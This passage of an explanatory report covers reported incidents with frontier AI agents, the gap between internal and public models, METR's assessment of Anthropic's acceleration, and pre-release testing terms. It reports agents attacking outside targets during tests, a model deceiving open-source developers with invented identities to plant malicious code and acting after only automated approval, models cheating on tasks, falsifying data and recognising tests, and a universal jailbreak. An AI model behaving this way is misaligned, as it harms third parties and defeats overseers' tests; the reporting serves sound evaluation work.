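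The same model was less likely to give up on difficult work, a fault OpenAI calls laziness. Training a model to keep going may also make it more likely to push past limits, and Jain described balancing the two as difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause while continuing to refine the underlying model. Shelving the release protects customers but does not by itself stop staff from using the model.

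### What could testing have caught?

Here a test "catches" a problem if it reveals the problem in time to prevent harm. The answers below are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has rerun these events with different tests.

| Case | Model's status | Date, and when the public learned | Final-checkpoint testing | Earlier testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal | Undated; 20 July | Unlikely with the existing tests, which missed the failures | Possibly, with tasks as long as the real work |
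| Hugging Face attack | Mainly an internal model; also GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | 11–13 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | No for the internal model, which had no planned release; doubtful for Sol if tested as a product | Probably, because the behaviour grew during training and staff saw signs in May |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Public versions exist | Earliest incidents in April; 30 July | Possibly, with a test of whether the model stops at real targets | Possibly, with the same test; checking the network would have been surer |
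| Anthropic, research model | Internal | By July; 30 July | No, unless Anthropic planned to release it | Checking the network would probably have prevented it |
| Contact with a public chatbot | Internal, in training | 20 September; 25 September | No, because training was unfinished | Yes, by testing the network controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased | Tests by late September; 28 September | Yes: tests before release led OpenAI to shelve it | Possibly sooner |

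Testing before release clearly succeeded in only one case, GPT-6.1 Astra, where it protected users as intended. In most of the other cases, a test just before release would have come too late, or would never have happened because the developer had no plan to release the model.

The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches all happened during tests, so just running the same tests sooner is not enough. More tests in an insecure environment could cause more incidents. Some evaluators want outsiders to test models while they are still in training, but Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that neither earlier testing nor tighter sandboxes solve the basic problem of containing something much smarter than the people trying to contain it. The sensible order is to attack the environment first, with people or with models the company already understands, and then put the new model in it.

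Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, arguing that testing through an interface could not expose the weaknesses in monitoring and containment that allowed these incidents. The events of 27 June and 20 September support their argument. In both cases the monitoring worked but the response to it failed, which an outsider with only a copy of the model could not have discovered. Even an outsider working inside the company would have helped only if the company had listened, because its own responders had received the alert in June.

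### How complete is the record?

The public record is certainly incomplete. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, has counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. The count is not limited to internal models at AI developers, and it excludes undisclosed incidents. OpenAI was faster than the median on the two main events, disclosing its part in the Hugging Face attack within ten days of the break-in and the September event within five. Anthropic's earliest breaches took at least three months to become public because the company did not know about them.

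Victims often don't know either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. In October, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Read Confidential Records at Indian Firms During Testing* (2026) reported that agents in research or evaluation had read confidential files at several Indian businesses. The businesses learned of it only because the developers told them. Outsiders occasionally find signs of an incident first. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce saw evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded.

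The record is also skewed towards the places where companies have looked. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found unauthorised access in six, or about one in 23,500. That rate cannot be applied to a model's everyday work in research and engineering, where tasks differ and the model may have more permissions. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examined the Hugging Face attack independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June.

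## How far ahead of public models are internal ones?

The public first heard of several models in these incidents because something had gone wrong with them. Two quantities describe how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Release lag is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. The capability gap is the difference in ability between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. People often quote the lag when they care about the gap, because dates are easier to find than an unreleased model's test scores.

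The size of the gap doesn't depend only on the length of the lag. A company might spend a year refining a model that is barely better than the one on sale, which makes the lag long but the gap small. Even a company that releases every model after six weeks can have a large gap, if each model is far better than the last. A model that never reaches customers has no release lag, although it may account for the entire gap. To express the gap as a length of time, we can ask how long ago the company's best internal model was only as good as its best released model is today. This is usually what people mean when they say the public is "four months behind".

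### Why outsiders get less

A developer's staff can have better AI than outsiders for five reasons. The most serious is that a company may never sell its best model, or may offer it only to a few partners, such as armed forces or hardware suppliers. Another is that staff can use a model before it is released to customers. Until early 2026 this delay made little practical difference, because it left outsiders only a few weeks behind and successive models were very similar.

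Safeguards can also restrict outsiders more than staff. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are configurations of one model, but some outside researchers have complained that Fable's filters block harmless work on strategy and AI safety. The difference may shrink if companies apply more safeguards to their own staff because they fear insiders or the models themselves.

Outsiders may also be unable to afford much use of a model, or may run into limits on how much the developer will sell. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that companies run their AI with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. That figure is loose, but even a much smaller ratio would let staff try many approaches to a problem when a customer can pay for only one.

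Staff can also fine-tune a model for their own tasks in ways that customers cannot. This advantage probably matters least, because a model that its developer has tuned for programming and research should do well on outsiders' programming and research too.

A capability gap, as the term is used here, arises only when a company delays releasing a model or never releases it. Safeguards, prices and tuning affect how much people can do with the same model, so comparing the benchmark scores of internal and public models understates the advantage of working at the company.

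### Lags on record

For most models, the public doesn't know when internal use began. The table below uses the earliest date by which each model was clearly in use or had finished training, so most of the lags are minimums.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first staff use | April 2026, to selected partners | About six weeks |
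| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, already in internal use | 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | Unreleased on 6 October | At least a few weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November | At least three months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August–September 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November | At least five weeks |
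| Anthropic's Model 4 | September–October 2026, end of training | Unreleased on 5 November | At least several days |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six weeks after giving staff the first early version, but only selected partners could use it. The general public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, in June, more than three months after staff got the early version. At first, the public could use Fable 5 only briefly.

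The 27-day lag for Astra is counted from 7 August, when OpenAI announced its pause of non-compliant internal work. That work had already begun, so the true lag was longer.

The mathematics model is unusual because outsiders could read its work but not use it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that the model had written. The model also produced the work behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

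An average of the completed lags would be misleading because it would include only models that companies eventually released and leave out those they have held longest. The lag for Anthropic's 2022 model, codenamed "Unreleased 2022" according to The Indian Express, is approaching four years and may never end, though a model that old adds nothing to today's gap between internal and public models.

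### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Suppose that a company's best internal model gains 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the best released models, and that the public always gets each level of ability four months late. The gap is the yearly rate multiplied by the lag in years:

15 × 4/12 = 5 points

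If internal progress doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap doubles as well:

30 × 4/12 = 10 points

Anyone who watches only public releases would not notice the acceleration at first. Suppose the rate of progress doubles on 1 January. By 1 March, the internal model has gained 5 points, while customers are using a model at the 1 November level, 2.5 points below the 1 January level. The gap is then 7.5 points, and by 1 May it reaches 10. Throughout those four months, public models keep improving at the old rate of 15 points a year.

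After 1 May, progress in public releases speeds up too. Public models still lag internal ones by four months, but they are now 10 points behind, a gap that used to take eight months to cover. If internal progress keeps getting faster, the gap in points will keep growing even if the lag stays at four months.

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a model four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long. If it doubles every two months, a model with the same lead can handle tasks four times as long.

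Real gaps fluctuate more than this, because they shrink on the day of a release and widen as the company finishes its next model. The calculation also assumes that internal progress has sped up, which METR set out to measure at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to the passages thezvi quotes, they saw benchmark scores for internal models, along with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them. Anthropic also gave them records of how efficiently it trained and ran its models, figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, and the results of internal surveys. They held about 15 interviews, which did not cover some particularly sensitive subjects. They also met often with two Anthropic researchers whom METR believed to be the company's best informed on measuring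 the acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured progress by scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

The unreleased models matter a great deal to this result. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Models 2, 3 and 4 as better than any model the public has seen. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. thezvi points out that a single jump at Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, could still explain the scores of the public models alone. He thinks the newer internal models rule that out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in the system card of one of Anthropic's Haiku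 models, to about 1.9. As in the example above, people who see only releases underestimate the acceleration.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the benchmark estimate. Most of the project's staff believed that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. In the example of 15 points a year and a four-month lag, those speed-ups would give gaps of 6.5 and 15 points. AECI and Epoch's index use different scales, so these gaps are illustrations, not estimates of Anthropic's actual gap.

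### How solid is the estimate?

Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates from the same scores that the rate is only about 1.4 times the old one. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises a similar possibility. Mythos costs about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times larger, and Anthropic could not keep increasing compute that quickly.

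METR, which saw Anthropic's own figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against Ord's reading, but outsiders can't settle the question from a curve of test scores. According to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, the scores were just the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion.

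Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against rivals' models instead of its own past. METR suggests that the company may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration among AI models in general in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. The figure of 1.9 therefore applies only to Anthropic compared with its own past, not to all developers together.

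METR says its estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because things other than AI contributed to Anthropic's research, or because the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR says the estimate may instead be too low because some growth rates had recently risen further, and because AECI has sometimes understated practical effects. In mathematics, for example, AI's scores have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

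Estimates of public models' abilities, one half of the comparison, are also becoming less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

METR thinks most of today's acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80%. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI helped mainly by assisting people and much less by doing research on its own. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

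### What staff reported

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The numbers come from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR calls them challenging to interpret, so they don't establish that the newer model is twice as useful as Mythos 5.

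People answering such a question must guess how long their work would have taken without a tool they now use all day. They must also decide what "productive" means, since a researcher who runs ten times as many experiments may learn only twice as much from them. METR (2026) asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work in its own survey on AI use. It considers respondents' trouble with complex quantitative questions the most severe problem with surveys of this kind.

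METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but it based that view on other evidence.

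A figure as high as 12 is at least compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the effect on researchers must be much larger than the effect on the company. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Her reasoning has three steps:

- **From overall progress to algorithms.** Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half and only algorithms speed up, they must advance three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
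- **From algorithms to labour.** Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. A rate 2 to 3 times as high then needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
- **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra arrives at a speed-up for researchers of about 10 times today.

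Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. Its agreement with the staff's figure of 12 is only mild support, because different assumptions at any step would change the result considerably, and she knew the staff's figure when she wrote.

The amount of code produced is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, given this increase, coding agents alone must have raised researchers' effective output more than twofold in every economic model he tried. This assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025, which may not be true of AI-written code. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him. His twofold lower bound is compatible with a twelvefold speed-up, but also with a much smaller one.

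### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include the detailed description of the data METR saw, its analysis of bottlenecks and most of its reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. METR could say publicly that Anthropic had made redactions and that its findings depended on the redacted material. It conceded that, as a result, the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

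METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details that might help other companies develop AI faster. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a precise account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. He said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, that he shared many of them, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

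McCandlish's argument is reasonable for withholding technical methods but weaker for withholding a model's overall score, from which a competitor could learn how good the model is but little about how to build it. The redactions also affect the dispute with Ord. METR found the hidden evidence more persuasive than the scores, but said much of it had several plausible interpretations. Because that evidence is hidden, readers can't tell whether a different team would have interpreted it the same way.

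The amount of secret data used in an assessment seems to affect how much of the assessment the public can read. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review published in October, drew only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing from it.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

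Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation could plausibly be the cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

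Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. In the public version, Anthropic said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. That is technically less than 2, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between the two, and readers of the public version could not have known how close it was.

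In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give an early warning, before the danger arrives.

In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had, based on METR's report and the text of the policy. In a later version of the filing, Anthropic said it had now crossed the threshold, citing both the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic did not say what it would do about this, only that it was evaluating the implications. The company's public position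 had moved from below the threshold to above it within about three months, during which customers had no access to the three newest models.

### What widens or narrows the gap

Competition and the need for revenue push companies to release their models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's assessment, and a model that only staff can use brings in no customers. But a company can increase its sales without selling its best model, either by improving an older one or by selling smaller models derived from the best one. In September, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 but kept Model 2 internal.

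Computing costs give companies a reason to delay releasing a model. Large models are expensive to run for millions of people, and chips that are serving customers can't be used for research. The more a model speeds up research, the more research a company gives up by using its chips to run the model for customers. Keeping the model internal also prevents competitors from using it in their own research.

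Safety holds can widen or narrow the gap, depending on what the company stops. Blocking only the release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, tends to widen the gap. A pause in training, like OpenAI's in September, slows internal development and gives releases time to catch up. The industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for that month would do the same if it applied to training as well as releases.

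Nobody has measured how strong these forces are. The dated cases suggest that commercial pressure still leads developers to release many of their best models within a few months, so the speed of internal progress probably matters more at present than any change in the lag before release. If Anthropic's rate of progress really has doubled, the company would have to halve its lag to keep the gap between its internal and public models the same. A developer that used to take four months to release a model would have to do so in two, including all pre-release testing.

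## What does testing before release cover?

A shorter release lag leaves less time for outside testing, which already happens quickly. OpenAI gave METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, received preliminary results on 1 August and released the model on 7 August. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. Four weeks from first access to release was generous, since most of the tests on the list lasted between three working days and three weeks.

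### From invitation to system card

The developer first chooses the testers and agrees with them which risks to examine. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. OpenAI has testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, then lets them query a checkpoint through an interface. On request, it may agree not to store what they send.

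By default, OpenAI shares models that it intends to release. Under terms published in November 2025, it offers deeper access, such as a helpful-only version, ["when the evaluations necessitate it"], which in practice leaves the decision to the company.

The testers then run their own tests and write up the results. OpenAI reviews the draft for confidential information and factual errors, and must approve it before the testers publish. METR disclosed that its GPT-5 report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams, a condition that applied to no other report on METR's website. The developer also publishes a summary in the model's system card. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that OpenAI lets testers check the facts in this summary but has the final say on what the card contains.

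A clause in OpenAI's sample contracts makes anything a tester learns from a "non-public" model confidential, which matters especially for internal models. A version or snapshot counts as non-public if the general public does not have it when the tester wants to publish. A tester who examined an early checkpoint may therefore still need permission to publish after a later version goes on sale. If OpenAI cancels the release, everything the tester found remains confidential unless OpenAI agrees otherwise. Another sample clause ends most confidentiality after two years, but not for trade secrets.

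Testers do publish under these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, published a summary in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and released a full report alongside it. Anyone may also test a model after its release and publish the results without asking OpenAI.

Testing before release doesn't necessarily happen before internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after the company had deployed it broadly to staff. xAI said that outsiders finished testing Grok 4 before its broad internal deployment.

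### The terms at five companies

In the table, OpenAI's tests are from the GPT-6 Astra system card, and its payment and publication terms are from November 2025. The other rows are from the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison, which combines company documents with survey answers. All of these companies have since released newer models, so their current terms may differ. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

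| Company and model | Outside testers and risks | Time allowed | Versions and chain of thought | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research: misalignment | Less than a week | Pre-release snapshots; chain-of-thought access undisclosed | Undisclosed | By testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | UK AISI and Apollo: alignment; SecureBio: biology; Irregular: hacking; Gray Swan: malicious instructions hidden in content; four unnamed firms: jailbreaks | Apollo three days; SecureBio four business days; others undisclosed | Pre-release checkpoints; helpful-only version for SecureBio; chain of thought for UK AISI and, on two days, Apollo | Offered to all testers | By testers, with OpenAI's approval |
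| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed: autonomy, hacking, weapons of mass destruction, societal risks | Longest: three to five weeks | Preview version with filters off; chain-of-thought access undisclosed | Yes | Undisclosed; Google staff write internal reports |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | None mentioned | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed; risks undisclosed | Longest: over five weeks | Helpful-only or base version; chain-of-thought access undisclosed | Undisclosed | By testers, after company review and possible redaction |

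According to published information, xAI gave testers the longest access, but it didn't name them, so nobody can ask what they did with it. OpenAI looks worse on length of access partly because its testers published how little time they had.

A company can also describe a test in too little detail for readers to interpret the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared model reports with a checklist of what readers need to know about a chemical or biological test. OpenAI's report on its o3 model fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory knowledge and 8 of 22 for another. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test.

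Commitments to outside testing also have exceptions. The European Union's voluntary code of practice asks signatories to bring in qualified outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a company does not have to do this if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if evaluators "cannot be secured after reasonable efforts". The second exception could become important as the number of models grows, because the whole field of outside evaluation consists of a few dozen organisations, according to NPR.

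### Voluntary testing by governments

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given models before release to UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute when it signed agreements with the two companies in 2024. The two bodies tested GPT-5's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and the safeguards around them. Anthropic gave UK AISI eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and gave CAISI a week that included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model or its safeguards. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Google, Meta and xAI did not name either body as a tester of the models in the table.

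The companies share pre-release versions, sometimes with safeguards off, and publish some of the findings in their system cards. UK AISI also publishes results itself, such as its evaluation of GPT-5.5. The model was the second to complete one of UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

A company does not have to act on a bad result. It can fix the problem, add safeguards or release the model anyway. This became a public dispute when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Before the release, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the method automatically over long exchanges.

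OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards and said its external red-teaming had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI could not properly test that configuration before the model went on sale. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, and that no developer should decide alone whether such a model is safe to release. He accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, and that monitoring users and banning accounts gave some further protection.

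Hashim's first complaint seems hard to rebut. A test that finds a flaw is useful, but only a second test can establish that the developer has fixed it, and UK AISI could not properly carry one out. Testing cannot settle whether a government should be able to stop a release, which is a legal and political question.

For Astra, OpenAI tracked testers' findings and its own fixes throughout the testing period. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary users, they were told which layer of the safeguards had blocked their attempts. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is better evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-5.5, although the company set the criteria and did not name the firms.

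### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI also tested how Astra behaves when nobody asks it to do harm. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It then checked whether Astra would stay within the exercise or attack outsiders if doing so might help it succeed. In particular, UK AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses.

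The test was entirely simulated. Other AI models wrote the responses that Astra received from its tools, so it could not reach a real network. In a separate, earlier UK AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol had live internet access and took unsanctioned actions there.

Astra wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects that were outside the exercise. It invented identities to deceive the projects' developers and made some legitimate contributions first to win their trust. UK AISI reported on 28 September that pre-release Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. UK AISI says Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

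The system card that OpenAI published on 3 September contains a lower figure from UK AISI, 60 of 499 runs (12%), when the instructions did not mention internet access. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs and may not be comparable.

When UK AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but they may not be enough for a company that runs thousands of agents, since at that rate about four in every thousand would still attack an outsider. Because there were only two cases, the true rate in this simulation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%.

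Misunderstanding does not fully explain the behaviour. In a subset of runs likely to provoke the behaviour, Astra considered the limits of its task every time and often exceeded them anyway. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

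UK AISI ran the test without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which filter hacking content. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with live internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets in the earlier exercise. A similar objection applies to the 29.2%, which measures the model without a protection that customers' versions have. It applies much less to the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, because removing the filters does not explain why the newer model attacked more than four times as often.

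That comparison conflicts with OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Astra behaved far better than Sol. But OpenAI planted a weakness inside the evaluation system, whereas UK AISI appeared to leave open a route to the outside world. A model can exploit one and not the other, so neither result supports a general claim that Astra is better or worse aligned than Sol.

We also can't infer how often Astra would attack real projects. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it rightly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much less worrying. UK AISI is cautious about this explanation because other companies' models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

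OpenAI released Astra with this finding in the card. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but omits that a UK government tester had found a large problem in this area.

### Too little time

SecureBio and OpenAI agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to test Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit that time, but then received only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators. According to the standard, a substantially new system often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio applies AEF-1, with additions of its own, to every model it assesses.

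Short access limits what testers can conclude as well as how many tests they run. UK AISI could not finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades them in practice. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it decided that developing the experiments it needed would take too long. Giving none was probably more useful to readers than a reassuring result from a rushed test.

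Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that testers accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". A tester who refuses may get no access.

Testers who start late could at least get the version that customers will use. xAI said it released the same version that went through its final round of tests. But Apollo received a near-final checkpoint of Astra, and OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after the test.

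### Drawing out a model's abilities

A capability test works only if the model performs as well as it can. Getting it to do so is called elicitation, and it depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. It also depends on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) the model is allowed to use. When UK AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated cyberattacks, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit.

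Two tests of Astra suggest how much a test's setup can affect its result. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for Sol, and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In the browser test by OpenAI's own experts, Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The targets differed, so the setup may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who had only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

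Refusals can also hide a model's ability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Astra refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability is presumably between the two scores, which is why SecureBio also tested a helpful-only version.

Scores can be too high as well. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR removed successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring. UK AISI found rule-breaking of this kind in all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it checked, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

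These problems are the main subject of OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, a month after the dispute over GPT-5.5. OpenAI asks evaluators to say exactly which claim a test supports. Testing a model's maximum ability requires the strongest realistic harness and budget, while comparing models requires the same conditions for each. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should call the result a lower bound. Reports should also explain how the evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

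OpenAI said it would advise testers on getting the most out of its models. It also asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, since many customers will use the model that way. It provides reasoning traces where a test needs them, and METR and Apollo have had access to these since GPT-5.

This advice is sound, and a test that followed it would be easier to interpret. But most of it concerns what evaluators should do. The playbook does not promise that outsiders can test safeguards again after the developer changes them, which UK AISI could not properly do with GPT-5.5. It also sets no minimum period of access. Stronger elicitation takes longer, so the advice is hard to follow in four days. OpenAI says in a footnote that it has not tried to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment.

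### Models that recognise a test

Tests of a model's tendencies are also limited by evaluation awareness, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, with an opportunity to falsify data. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short time available, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

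A simple model shows why. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Let *a* be the share of runs it recognises and *p* the share of the remaining runs in which it misbehaves. Testers then observe a rate of

*r* = (1 − *a*) × *p*, so *p* = *r* / (1 − *a*).

With *r* = 0.17% and *a* = 41.1%, *p* is about 0.29%, which is still very low. But Apollo could count only the runs in which Astra wrote about being tested. If Astra had recognised 99% of the runs as tests, without always writing so, the same *r* would imply a rate of 17% in situations it believed were real. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a low observed rate is weak evidence unless we also know how often the model recognised the test.

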